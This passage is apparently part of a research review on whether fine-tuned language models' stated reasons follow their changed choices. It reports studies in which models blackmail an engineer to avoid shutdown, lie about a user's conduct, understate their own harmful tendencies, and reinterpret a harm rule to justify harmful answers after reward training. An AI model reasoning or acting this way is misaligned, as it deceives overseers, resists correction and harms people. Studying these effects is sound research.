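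These reactions are brief texts, which carry much more information than a single letter. Still, the results show that newer models can learn something general from narrow data and apply it when they explain an event. The effect also weakened when Wu and colleagues mixed reactions from a second belief into the training data. Xu and colleagues' examples shared no belief, since each one reversed whatever the model had first said about that topic.

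*The Value Axis* (2026) comes closer to training on choices alone. It used DPO to train 50 models to pick one preferred word, such as "accordion", over three or four random alternatives. It then measured the "value" a model assigns to each word, using a previously identified direction in the models' activations that tracks how well things are going. The preferred word's value rose, even in ordinary sentences, such as one about cruise ship entertainers who play the accordion. Training ten models to avoid a word had a modest effect, with the avoided word having the lowest value in 27.3% of cases, up from 21.9%. Training on a pure choice task can therefore change how a model represents an option outside that task. However, few models have a prior value about words like "accordion", so this experiment doesn't test a new choice against an old reason.

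### Models that describe their new preferences

The best-known evidence that self-descriptions follow choices comes from *Tell Me About Yourself*, in which Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some models on risky decisions and others on cautious ones. When asked about their attitudes to risk, the models trained on risky decisions described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that nothing in the prompt revealed the training, and that the training examples never stated the tendency. The models must have learned the self-description along with the choices.

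It takes very little training capacity to produce this effect. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 2 9B with low-rank adapters of different sizes. Each adapter adds to a weight matrix W a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

output = (W + (α/r)BA) × input

Here r is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be, and α scales its strength. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a 4,000 by 14,000 matrix, that means training 18,000 numbers instead of 56 million. A rank-1 adapter can only shift the layer's output along one fixed line, by an amount that depends on the input.

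Bozoukov and colleagues found that training one rank-1 adapter on one layer was enough for a model to describe its learned behavior. After training on risky decisions, all of the model's answers about its attitude to risk counted as accurate, the same as with a rank-32 adapter on every layer. A separate model trained to write insecure code described its code correctly in 85% of answers, against 82% with the larger adapter. In a game where the model tries to get someone to say a secret word, the small adapter scored 66% and 56% on the two words tested, slightly worse than the large one. These results are for the best layer in each task, so a rank-1 adapter on a randomly chosen layer might do worse.

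They also did this without the adapter, by searching for a single steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the activations) that made the risky choices in the training data more likely. Adding it to the original model made all of its self-descriptions risk-seeking too. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the same result for risk and suggests that adapters and steering vectors both push a model towards a general representation it already has. If so, at least one choice and one self-description share an internal cause, contrary to what Xu and colleagues propose about words and deeds in general.

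But the vector might do something cruder, such as making words related to risk more likely in every context. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, illustrates this problem with a hypothetical model whose neurons researchers stimulate to produce the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model would begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love", without having recognised anything about its own state. A model fine-tuned to gamble could be doing much the same when it answers "risk" after being offered the words "risk" and "safety". The answer is accurate and depends on the training, but it may not involve any knowledge of how the model chooses.

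Plunkett and colleagues set a harder task, in which no single word gives the answer. They invented 100 characters, each of whom faces one kind of decision: Macbeth buys condos and Thor buys refrigerators. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height or natural light. The character prefers whichever option has the higher weighted total:

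score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where each ω is a weight and each o is the option's value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −40 for floor area, and the two condos are equal on everything else. A bright, large condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40. A duller, tiny one with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth buys the tiny one.

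Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, and never showed them the weights. They then used a new set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, which correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a decision and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their own earlier choices.

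The correlations between reported and actual weights were:

| Model being asked | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. This is far better than the original models could guess, even though the fine-tuning used only choices. Many explanations could still be wrong about particular attributes. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose in a certain way may simply have made the models more likely to report the matching weights.

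### Practice at explaining

The last row of the table comes from a second round of training, in which Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had not been trained to have. For 100 new characters, where the models relied on their own ideas about, for example, what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Before this second round, the models described their untrained preferences about as imperfectly as their trained ones.

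Practice helped much more when the questions were open-ended. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models, each with a known behaviour such as always choosing the cheapest home or playing down fire risks. They then trained one extra adapter across many of these models to make each describe its own behaviour, and tested it on models not used in that training. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate was 37.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

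The models probably had much of this information already. Adding a single trained vector at one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model made its descriptions correct 2.38 times as often, and a vector that small can hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours. But the adapter also made models report behaviours they didn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training data.

Differences in the questions explain much of the gap between this figure of under 10% and the 100% that Bozoukov and colleagues found for risk. Bozoukov and colleagues asked, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and in another prompt they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. Shenoy and colleagues asked, for example, whether the model had any unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts. A model can pick the right word from two and still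 fail to raise the subject unprompted. The gambler also explains its choices in free text without being offered the word "risk".

None of this shows what happens to a trained explanation when the behaviour later changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested that directly. In one of their tasks, Qwen3 8B answers a multiple-choice question containing a hint such as "Hint: A", and then explains whether its answer would change without the hint. Removing the hint shows whether the explanation is right. The researchers took all the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and trained the model to reproduce them, while a second term in the loss held its behaviour near the original:

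loss = error on the original explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

The behaviour drifted a little anyway. On some questions, the original model had followed the hint and the new one didn't, or the reverse, so the explanation in the training data was out of date. In these cases, the new model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, even though the training had never shown it a description of that behaviour. The figure was 82% in a task about moral judgements and 63% in a task about refusing requests.

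With λ set to zero, the result reversed. The model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations now fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the gambler that still talks about caution, because the explanations describe how the model used to choose. The cause differs, however. Guo and colleagues had taught the model those explanations directly, whereas the gambler's come from its earlier training.

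Guo and colleagues then added data that changed the model's behaviour without explaining it, which is closer to choice-only training. They invented nonsense questions that the model could have no opinion about and taught it the answers. The model had practised explaining only its answers to ordinary questions. It still correctly explained how its answers to the nonsense questions depended on hints 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time for nonsense questions it had never seen. They also tried realistic data, including blunt refusals and warm conversations that make models more sycophantic, and the explanations again changed with the behaviour.

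The new data arrived while the model was still practising explanations and still being trained to keep its behaviour on the original task. The gambler's developer would more likely take a finished model and train it on letters, with no explanations in the data. Guo and colleagues' results don't show that a model that had previously learned to explain itself would keep its explanations up to date during this training.

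They also looked for a mechanism shared by the answers and the explanations. They copied activations from one prompt into another and recorded how much each swap changed the answer and how much it changed the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model whose explanations changed along with its choices, and at 0.53 in the one trained with λ at zero. Xu and colleagues asked whether what a model says and what it does depend on the same internal knowledge. The answer may vary between models, since two copies of the same model differed after slightly different training.

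It's less clear what makes the coupling appear. When Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the explanations, the model's account of its own behaviour stayed up to date only if at least about 70% of them were right. But explanations from a Llama model also worked, even though they agreed with the original Qwen model's on just 53% of examples. Random errors may do more damage than another model's systematic ones, or the 70% figure may apply only to that set-up.

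Training a model on facts about itself can also make its descriptions of itself outdated. *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour, such as how often each gave up a correct answer under pressure. The models learned to predict these rates, but the same training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Learning to predict their overall rates also did not make the models better at predicting their answers to specific questions.

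### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Same lesson in every example? | Question after training | Practice at explaining? | Did the model's account follow its choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | Opinion on the topic, two options | No | Seldom, and unpredictably |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Yes | General tendency, often one word | No | 100% for risk, 85% for insecure code |
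| Plunkett and colleagues | Yes, for each character | Weight of each attribute | Added later | Partly, then more closely |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Mostly | Open questions about behaviour | With the adapter | Under 10%, then up to 77% |
| Guo and colleagues | Depends on the added data | Effect of removing a hint or other cue | Yes | Usually, with behaviour held near the original |

One natural explanation is that models easily report new preferences but keep reporting old values that training contradicts. Plunkett and colleagues asked their model to imagine being Macbeth, whose taste in ceilings was random. The model had no reason to favor a different taste for him, and the training did not contradict any value of its own. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models against answers the models had given as themselves.

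The insecure code experiment is evidence that this explanation is incomplete. An instruction-trained coding assistant should normally favour secure code. After Bozoukov and colleagues trained one to write vulnerable code, it said in 85% of answers that its code was insecure, so it could describe its new behaviour even though that behaviour contradicted its old standard. In Guo and colleagues' refusal task, the model's explanations also followed changes in when it refused, although less reliably than in their other two tasks.

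Models may still favour respectable answers when describing themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models rated their own harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than the same behaviour in AI agents generally. On a test of dangerous tendencies, they denied nearly all of them when asked about themselves. If training teaches a model something it would normally disown, its self-description may lag behind its behaviour for this reason. This would be less of a problem for a model trained to gamble, because gambling is less disreputable. The cleanest test would train the same model on equally strong preferences, some that agree with its old values and some that oppose them. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights already contain a mild version of this comparison, because some go against common tastes, such as a preference for small condos. However, an overall correlation can't show whether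 the models reported those weights less accurately.

How much the training examples agree seems to matter at least as much. When a few hundred gambles all favor risk, a small general change, such as "prefer risk", fits them better than hundreds of separate exceptions. No such change fits reversed opinions on competition, school attendance and making one's parents proud, so the easiest thing to learn may be the answer letter for each question. This would explain why a single vector was enough for risk, why more varied situations helped Xu and colleagues' models, and why a second belief weakened the effect in Wu and colleagues' work. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared consistent and scattered choices with everything else held equal. If it is right, though, a model trained on risky gambles should end up calling itself a risk-taker.

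A model's answer to "Do you prefer risk or safety?" wouldn't settle how it explains a particular choice, because that question is about a tendency, while "Why did you pick B?" asks for a justification of one act. Plunkett and colleagues came closest to the second question when they asked models for the weights they used in a particular kind of decision, but a model that answers only in numbers can't describe a gamble as cautious. Guo and colleagues also asked about single answers, but only about what would happen without a hint. A model that has learned to answer with a letter may give no justification at all, as happened when Mendi and Bent trained on the decision token alone.

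One of Lindsey's experiments shows that an explanation of a single output can be wrong even when it depends on the model's internal state. The experiment put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it didn't belong, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern representing "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Fine-tuning might similarly lead the gambler to treat B as its own choice and defend it. It could do so with its old language of caution or with new language about expected winnings, and we can't tell which from Lindsey's experiment or the ones on self-description.

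A researcher could test this by asking the same model, fine-tuned to choose gambles, whether it prefers risk and why it chose B. If it says it prefers risk but explains B as the careful option, its description of itself has changed to match its choices, but the reasons it gives have not.

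## Training data that contain reasons as well as choices

If the gambler's developer gives a reason in every training example, such as "B, because the flip is worth more on average," the model should cite caution less often than one trained on letters alone, because it has learned a different reason to give. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on norms of fairness comes close to this case, but it had no matching model trained on the actions without the rules.

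### A cynical rule for every action

Nguyen and colleagues used Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday situations, many from Reddit, with short moral "rules of thumb" written by human annotators. They kept rules about fairness and cheating on which more than 75% of annotators agreed, and trained on 2,894 records, each pairing a situation with a rule and an action. GPT-5 mini wrote an opposite rule and action for each situation to create a second, norm-breaking version. It was instructed to justify behaviour as "strategic self-protection or reputation management" against hostile readers. The norm-breaking data therefore included a new reason for the choices, and the word "reputation" appears in them 1,303 times.

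The researchers trained two copies each of Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Pixtral 12B, one on each version of the data, using small adapters (rank 4) and at most 300 training steps. They then gave both the originals and the copies dilemmas about whether to conceal or reveal something. In one, Dave is mining cryptocurrency at work, and his AI assistant can either say so or claim that he is running a simulation. The original Llama told the truth because "honesty is the best policy", while the norm-breaking copy lied, citing Dave's privacy and the risk of disciplinary action.

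Two of the researchers, who didn't know which model had written which reply, coded the main reason in 20 replies per condition. In the original Llama, 8 replies cited safety or rules, 8 cited moral principles and 4 cited self-interest (20%). After norm-breaking training, 17 cited self-interest (85%) and 3 cited moral principles. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for self-interest run from about 8% to 42% before training and from 64% to 95% after.

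Llama mostly gave new reasons, and much of their wording came from the training data. Self-interested and prosocial keywords that were more common in the norm-breaking data also tended to be more common in the trained model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

About 70% of Qwen's rationales stayed moral after the same training, so it looks more like a model that keeps its old reasons. But a reason counts as retained only if the choice changed, and Qwen may have had less to change. In the published examples, the original Qwen and both trained copies all lied for Dave, for much the same reasons. Pixtral is even harder to interpret because about 55% of the original model's replies were incoherent or contradictory. For all three models, the percentages cover every coded reply, not only those where the choice changed, so nobody can calculate a retained-reason rate from them.

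The best candidate for a reinterpreted value is still the use of "setting boundaries" to excuse secrecy. The evidence is weak because it rests on phrase counts. The original Llama also talked about setting boundaries, and in Pixtral the phrase "set clear boundary" was typical of norm-following replies. Keeping a secret can also be a good way to respect someone's boundaries.

That ambiguity affects the whole experiment. Nguyen and colleagues describe concealment as the safe option in the dilemmas, because it protects privacy or confidentiality, but treat it as misaligned in their results. A model that cites confidentiality may therefore be applying its old value correctly if concealment is safe, or making an excuse if it's misaligned. The coding is inconsistent too. The guide lists "confidentiality" as a sign of safety compliance, but the published examples label a Qwen reply warning of a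 breach of confidentiality as self-interested. The self-interest category also includes protecting the user, so a reason that mostly concerns Dave counts as selfish. These problems don't easily explain the difference between the Llama versions, since the coders were blind to the condition, but "self-interest" describes what changed only loosely.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A prompt declaring truth "the highest good" produced moral reasons in 100% of the coded replies from all three Llama versions. This is weak evidence that the old reasons survived the training, because the prompt itself supplied the moral reasons and the original Llama had given such reasons only 40% of the time. A prompt about loyalty and self-preservation produced self-interested reasons in 85% of the original Llama's replies,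 without any fine-tuning. Prompts can therefore replace a model's reasons whether or not it has been fine-tuned, which makes them a poor test of what fine-tuning has left in place.

### When the rule and the action disagree

In a separate test, the models read 1,819 new situations and wrote both a rule of thumb and an action that reflects it. GPT-5 mini then judged whether the reply fitted the ordinary norm and whether its action matched its rule. Adding up the mismatched replies gives these totals:

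| Model | Original | After norm-following training | After norm-breaking training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.4% | 25.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen | 0.5% | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| Pixtral | 15.1% | 45.8% | 14.1% |

In all three models, training on ordinary norms left more mismatches than training on cynical ones, even though it changed the models' moral stance less. The way the data were written may explain this. GPT-5 mini wrote each cynical rule together with its action, and nearly all the rules shared a theme of self-protection. A model that learns this theme can use it to produce both the rule and the action. The ordinary rules came from many annotators and had no common theme. The ordinary examples were also shorter, averaging 10 words for the rule and 7 for the action, compared with 24 and 26 in the cynical data, which left less room to connect the two.

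The format of the ordinary rules may matter too. A rule of thumb often judges a deed, so "It's wrong to cheat on a test" can be paired with the action "cheating on a test". A model that copies this format will state a decent rule and then give a bad action. This could explain why 9.5% of the norm-following Llama's replies were mismatched and also went against the ordinary norm, compared with 0.2% for each of the other two Llama versions. If so, part of the 25.2% comes from the format of the data and has little to do with values.

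The norm-breaking Llama's mismatches follow a different pattern. About 36% of its replies still fitted the ordinary norm, and in nearly half of those the rule and the action disagreed. Among the 64% that broke the norm, only about 0.3% were mismatched. The rule and action almost always agreed when the model had fully adopted the cynical outlook, and disagreed when it had changed only partway. But the published categories don't show whether the rule or the action had changed, so they don't distinguish a decent rule followed by a cynical action, which would resemble a retained reason, from the reverse.

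The measure of whether rule and action matched is unreliable. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same replies, its agreement with GPT-5 mini on this question had a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 on whether the reply fitted the norm. GPT-5 mini had also written the cynical training data, so it may have found that style of reply more coherent. The ranking of the two kinds of training is therefore uncertain. Llama's rise from 1.4% is harder to dismiss as a judging error, although the layout of the data could account for some of it.

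### Reasons for some choices and not others

A developer is unlikely to write a reason for every choice a model might make, so it matters whether reasons learned for some choices carry over to others. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-CTRL* with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and chance of landing heads. They trained a model on sequences of flips from every coin and, for 50 of the coins, also trained it to state the chance of heads.

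The model could then state the chances for those 50 coins, though it may have memorised them. For 40 of the others, it produced suitable flips but couldn't describe them. The R² between its reports and its own flips was −0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and a negative score means that giving the same average answer for every coin would have been more accurate. Training the model to explain half of its choices had not taught it to explain the rest.

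Pres and colleagues then rewarded the model when its reports predicted its own flips, without telling it the right answers. The score for the 40 coins rose to 0.65. For ten other coins not used in this training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the stated chances for 90 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten. Explanations can carry over to new choices, but in this experiment they carried over well only after the model had practised on many more coins.

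The gambler could have the same trouble if the developer supplies reasons only for questions about money. It might give the new reason when asked about money but still cite caution when it recommends a risky job. This is a guess, because a model has no prior value about an imaginary coin, while the gambler's old value could make the transfer harder.

Pres and colleagues used the same method on refusals. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handled requests involving discrimination, it said it would not respond to them, but it then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. They rewarded the model for describing rules that matched its behavior. A second model's predictions of refusals, based on those rules, improved from 36% to 92%. A developer could in principle use this method to remove retained reasons without changing the new choices, so that the gambling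 model would stop calling itself careful but continue to gamble.

### Better reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic's researchers have used reasons in training data for the opposite purpose, to improve a model's choices. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with Claude Sonnet 4. In three fictional tests, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

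The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions about honesty, uncertainty and respect for human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The reasoning in these answers was the explanation shown to the user, since the researchers had switched off the model's private thinking.

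This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including reasons, because the first set of answers contained reasons too. In a published example, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The extra instructions also changed whole answers, including what the assistant did instead of misbehaving. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need to train one model on a set of answers and another on the same answers with the explanations deleted.

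The quality of the explanations, or at least of the answers containing them, seems to have mattered more than their presence. Kutasov and colleagues built another dataset in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice did as well as 85 million tokens of data resembling the tests, bringing the rate down to about 1%. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document of rules and values. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, even though the answers still gave explanations. Likewise, training Mendi and Bent's assistant on its own unimproved reasoning didn't help it with its hardest decisions.

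The advice data are also encouraging because training the model to advise other people improved its behaviour when it had to act for itself. Models often behave differently when advising than when acting, so developers can't assume that such training will transfer.

A published pair of replies shows how a model can keep a stated goal but choose differently. In the test, the AI is told to serve American interests and then threatened with replacement. A model without the advice training describes blackmail as ethically grey in its reasoning but goes ahead, because a decommissioned AI can no longer serve those interests. After the training, the model still accepts the goal but reasons that only legitimate means can serve it, and it allows the replacement. A search for mentions of American interests would find the same value in both replies. The goal came from the prompt, so it isn't a prior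 value as defined here, but the second reply has the same structure as a reinterpretation, in this case one that improves the behaviour.

### Documents that explain the rules

Developers can also teach a model reasons before training it on any choices, by training it on documents about its rules. Kutasov and colleagues generated articles, discussions and other texts about Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories explain why a character acts as it does. Training on a large mixture of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the texts resembled the test.

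The resulting models answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may describe the values of the character in its training data without attributing all of them to itself, so the two questions could give different baselines for measuring prior values.

The mixture contained both explanations and examples of good behaviour, so we can't tell from it which of them had the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented shipping business. An AI clerk assigns crews to voyages, following either a charter based on qualifications and fair turns or the lowest price. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 50 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments that named a crew without giving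 a reason. The charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew in every assignment, so the answers alone didn't indicate which motive to learn.

When the two later conflicted, the model chose the charter's crew 65% of the time, compared with 22% for a control model that had read unrelated documents. The figure was 37% when the documents described the charter without worked examples, so the examples accounted for most of the gain.

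Baines and colleagues also added reasons to the assignments by wrapping the answers in phrases such as "Registry precedence preserved", which presented the choice as one made under the charter. This had no strong effect on later choices. The kind of reason used may explain why Kutasov and colleagues got different results. Baines and colleagues used stock phrases that would fit almost any assignment, whereas the Claude answers discussed the situation at hand. A stock phrase gives a model little help in deciding a new case, and the model can learn to repeat it like a disclaimer. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

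If a model learns reasons from documents and choices from answers that give no reasons, its choices can change while its stated reasons stay the same. When Baines and colleagues made a small share of the assignments favour the cheaper crew over the one the charter prescribed, another model that had read about the charter began choosing mostly by price. In conversation, it still recited the charter and said it preferred following rules to making money.

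Explaining why a rule exists may make it harder for a model to reinterpret the rule. "Avoid risky bets" leaves the gambler free to argue that a particular bet isn't risky. "Avoid risky bets, because people who lose their savings may never recover" leaves less room, since the gambler would also have to show that the savings are safe. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Li, Wichers and colleagues. Their paper, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), compared a document of bare rules with one that also explained the values behind the same rules. The explanations reduced what the paper calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them.

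This is the most direct evidence that reasons in the training data can prevent one form of retained reason. But Li, Wichers and colleagues used a fixed set of tests and did not then reward the models for breaking the rules. When Khursheed and colleagues did reward models for breaking the rules, the motivation given for the rules made little difference.

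## Rewarding a choice that an earlier rule forbids

When a reward depends only on a model's final answer, training doesn't directly reward or penalize what the model writes about its rules. The model can use any reasoning that leads to the rewarded answer, and one easy way to get there is to keep citing the rule but interpret it more loosely.

### How a rule can survive in the reasoning

Suppose the gambler reasons before it answers, and a developer trains it with GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. The developer samples sixteen replies and gives one point for B, the gamble, and none for A, the sure $50. All sixteen begin, "Avoiding a loss matters more than a bigger prize." Twelve then pick A. The other four argue that $50 won't last the week, so the gamble is the careful option, and pick B.

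GRPO converts each score into an advantage, which measures how well a reply did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each B reply has an advantage of about 1.73 and each A reply about −0.58. In the simplest version of the algorithm, training pushes the probability of every token in a reply up or down in proportion to the reply's advantage. The shared opening sentence gets four upward pushes of 1.73 and twelve downward pushes of 0.58, which cancel out. The argument that the flip is careful is only pushed up, while the argument for the $50 is only pushed down. After enough rounds, the model still begins by citing caution, but it then argues that the gamble is the careful choice and takes it.

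Real replies vary more than this. If some don't mention caution and pick B more often than the rest, training favours leaving it out, and the model gradually stops citing its old reason. A penalty on long replies would have the same effect, since citing a rule makes a reply longer. If no reply interprets caution loosely, training can't reinforce that reading. The result therefore depends on what the model already tends to write. A model is most likely to reinterpret a rule if it already checks its rules habitually and occasionally interprets them loosely.

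A reply that says caution favours the $50 and then chooses B would also earn the point. But a model is unlikely to write B after reasoning that way, so training has few such replies to reinforce. This may be why the models' reasoning in the experiments below mostly showed reinterpretation.

### Rules supplied in the prompt

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, they rewarded it for making a particular choice: a safe option over a risky one, the risky option over the safe one, an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one, or the delayed payoff over the immediate one. Each setting had only 230 to 238 training examples, and ten passes through them were usually enough for the model to reach the maximum reward.

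After training, Howe and Carroll tested the models on 58 to 62 new questions per setting, this time with a constitution in the prompt that required the opposite of the behaviour they had rewarded. A model rewarded for gambling, for example, was now told to follow principles that favoured safety. Models with more training followed the constitution less, and an automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, found more motivated reasoning in their replies.

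Models trained to gamble explained away principles of caution, and models trained to play safe did the same with principles that favoured risk. One model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate payoff and said it might not even need the delayed one in a year. In the harmful-request setting, a model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism. So the effect doesn't depend on harmful content or on a general tendency to take risks.

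To check the judge, one researcher rated 50 replies on the same five-point scale. The researcher's score matched the judge's in 27 cases and was within one point in 46. In one case, the two scores were at opposite ends of the scale. This is good agreement, but all 50 replies came from the eighth round of a single setting, so it is weaker evidence about the other four settings.

Even if raters agree, an argument may have looked motivated partly because it ended in a forbidden choice, since the judge saw the constitution as well as the reasoning. Howe and Carroll observe that fully genuine reasoning declined closely in step with obedience to the constitution. The rise in motivated reasoning could therefore come mostly from a rise in violations, while the reasoning behind a typical violation stayed the same from round two to round ten. To tell whether that reasoning changed, a researcher would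 have to count motivated reasoning only among violations, much as the retained-reason rate counts only changed choices.

The prompt supplied the constitution's rules and told the model to work through them one by one, so citing them doesn't alone show that the model retained them as reasons. In the main version, the model also had to write down what it thought was the correct response before it reached the principles, which encourages it to justify a choice it has already made. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to follow the constitution. Obedience was higher on average, but in most settings it still declined during training, and motivated reasoning usually still rose, though less smoothly. The order of the main prompt seems to have increased the effect, but not to have been its only cause.

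The harmful-request setting is the closest to a case of a retained reason, because Llama already had a relevant value before training. It first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but gave instructions after four rounds of training. The constitution in its prompt then included an instruction to consider the risks of its answer, a concern the model had once acted on. But a later mention of safety could come from either the old value or the prompt, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

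Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and every training example rewarded the behaviour that the constitution would later forbid. A company's data would rarely be so one-sided. Howe and Carroll ask what would happen if only 5% of the data were problematic, but their results don't show this.

### A rule and its opposite, both learned in training

Khursheed and colleagues avoided the problem of the prompt by training the rules into the model first. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and a constitution with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model rarely had this cheese preference, so the last rule makes it easy to see whether the training worked.

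This character training had three stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents about the rules, then from answers that the original model had written with the constitution in view, including its reasoning about which rules applied. Finally, it went through RL in which a judge scored its answers against the constitution. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When asked why, they gave the sort of reason they had learned. A model whose constitution simply assigned the rules cited the constitution, and a model whose constitution derived them from loyalty to America talked about American jobs and industry.

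The next stage rewarded the models for breaking the harm rule. They earned points for full answers to harmful requests when the requests came in a particular format, and lost points for answering the same requests in ordinary wording. The scorer saw the plain request and the final answer but never the reasoning. This table gives the share of new harmful requests, in the rewarded format, that each kind of model answered harmfully:

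| Model | Before this reward | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |

Character training delayed the harmful behaviour without preventing it, but the character-trained models still reasoned very differently from the original model. By the end of the reward training, they reasoned that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers. The original model did so for 34% of its harmful answers after the same reward training. It often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary task.

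One character-trained model called a shiv "just a small weapon". Another, asked about using stolen credit card details, cited its fifth rule by number and concluded that it was complying because the crime would not physically hurt anyone. The model still checked the rule it had learned, but reinterpreted it to permit something it had previously refused.

The constitution was meant to close this loophole. Its harm rule covered an answer's real-world effects, however the user phrased the request, and it required the model to check every request for potential harm, even one that looked routine. The models still checked for harm, but they no longer applied the rule's standard when they did.

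Part of the gap between 92% and 34% arises because the character-trained models' reasoning more often described the request as harmful or discussed whether to answer it. Such reasoning came before about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, compared with 24% for the original model. But when Khursheed and colleagues looked only at the answers that followed such reasoning, the character-trained models still narrowed the rule in about 72% of them, compared with 25% for the original model. So character training seems to have affected how the models reasoned about whether to answer, as well as how often they did so.

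The true retained-reason rate is probably lower than 92%, because the judge used a broader definition than this report does. It counted reasoning that a request was only hypothetical, or that adding a warning made the answer acceptable, and neither has to mention the prior rule. Nearly every harmful answer was still a changed choice, since the character-trained models had refused almost all of these requests before the reward. The labels look fairly reliable, as a second judge from another company agreed with the first on a sample of 250 answers, with a kappa of 0.88.

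The models also wrote these reasons to themselves before answering, and might give a different explanation to a user who asked afterwards why they had helped. The experiment has no baseline showing how the models would have justified a harmful answer before the opposing reward. Perhaps the character-trained models would have argued the same way from the start, on the rare occasions when they gave such an answer.

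### Where the habit might come from

Removing the harm rule from the constitution made little difference to how often the model refused harmful requests in the rewarded format. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the character training without that rule to produce a control model. Before the opposing reward, this model too refused almost every such request. After 60 steps, it answered 58.7% of them harmfully, compared with 55% to 64% for the models that had learned the rule.

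So something other than the rule made these models slower to change. They may have given fewer harmful answers at the start than the original model, which already answered 8% of the requests, so GRPO had fewer differences in score to learn from. This would explain why models with and without the harm rule were slowed by about the same amount, though Khursheed and colleagues did not test it directly.

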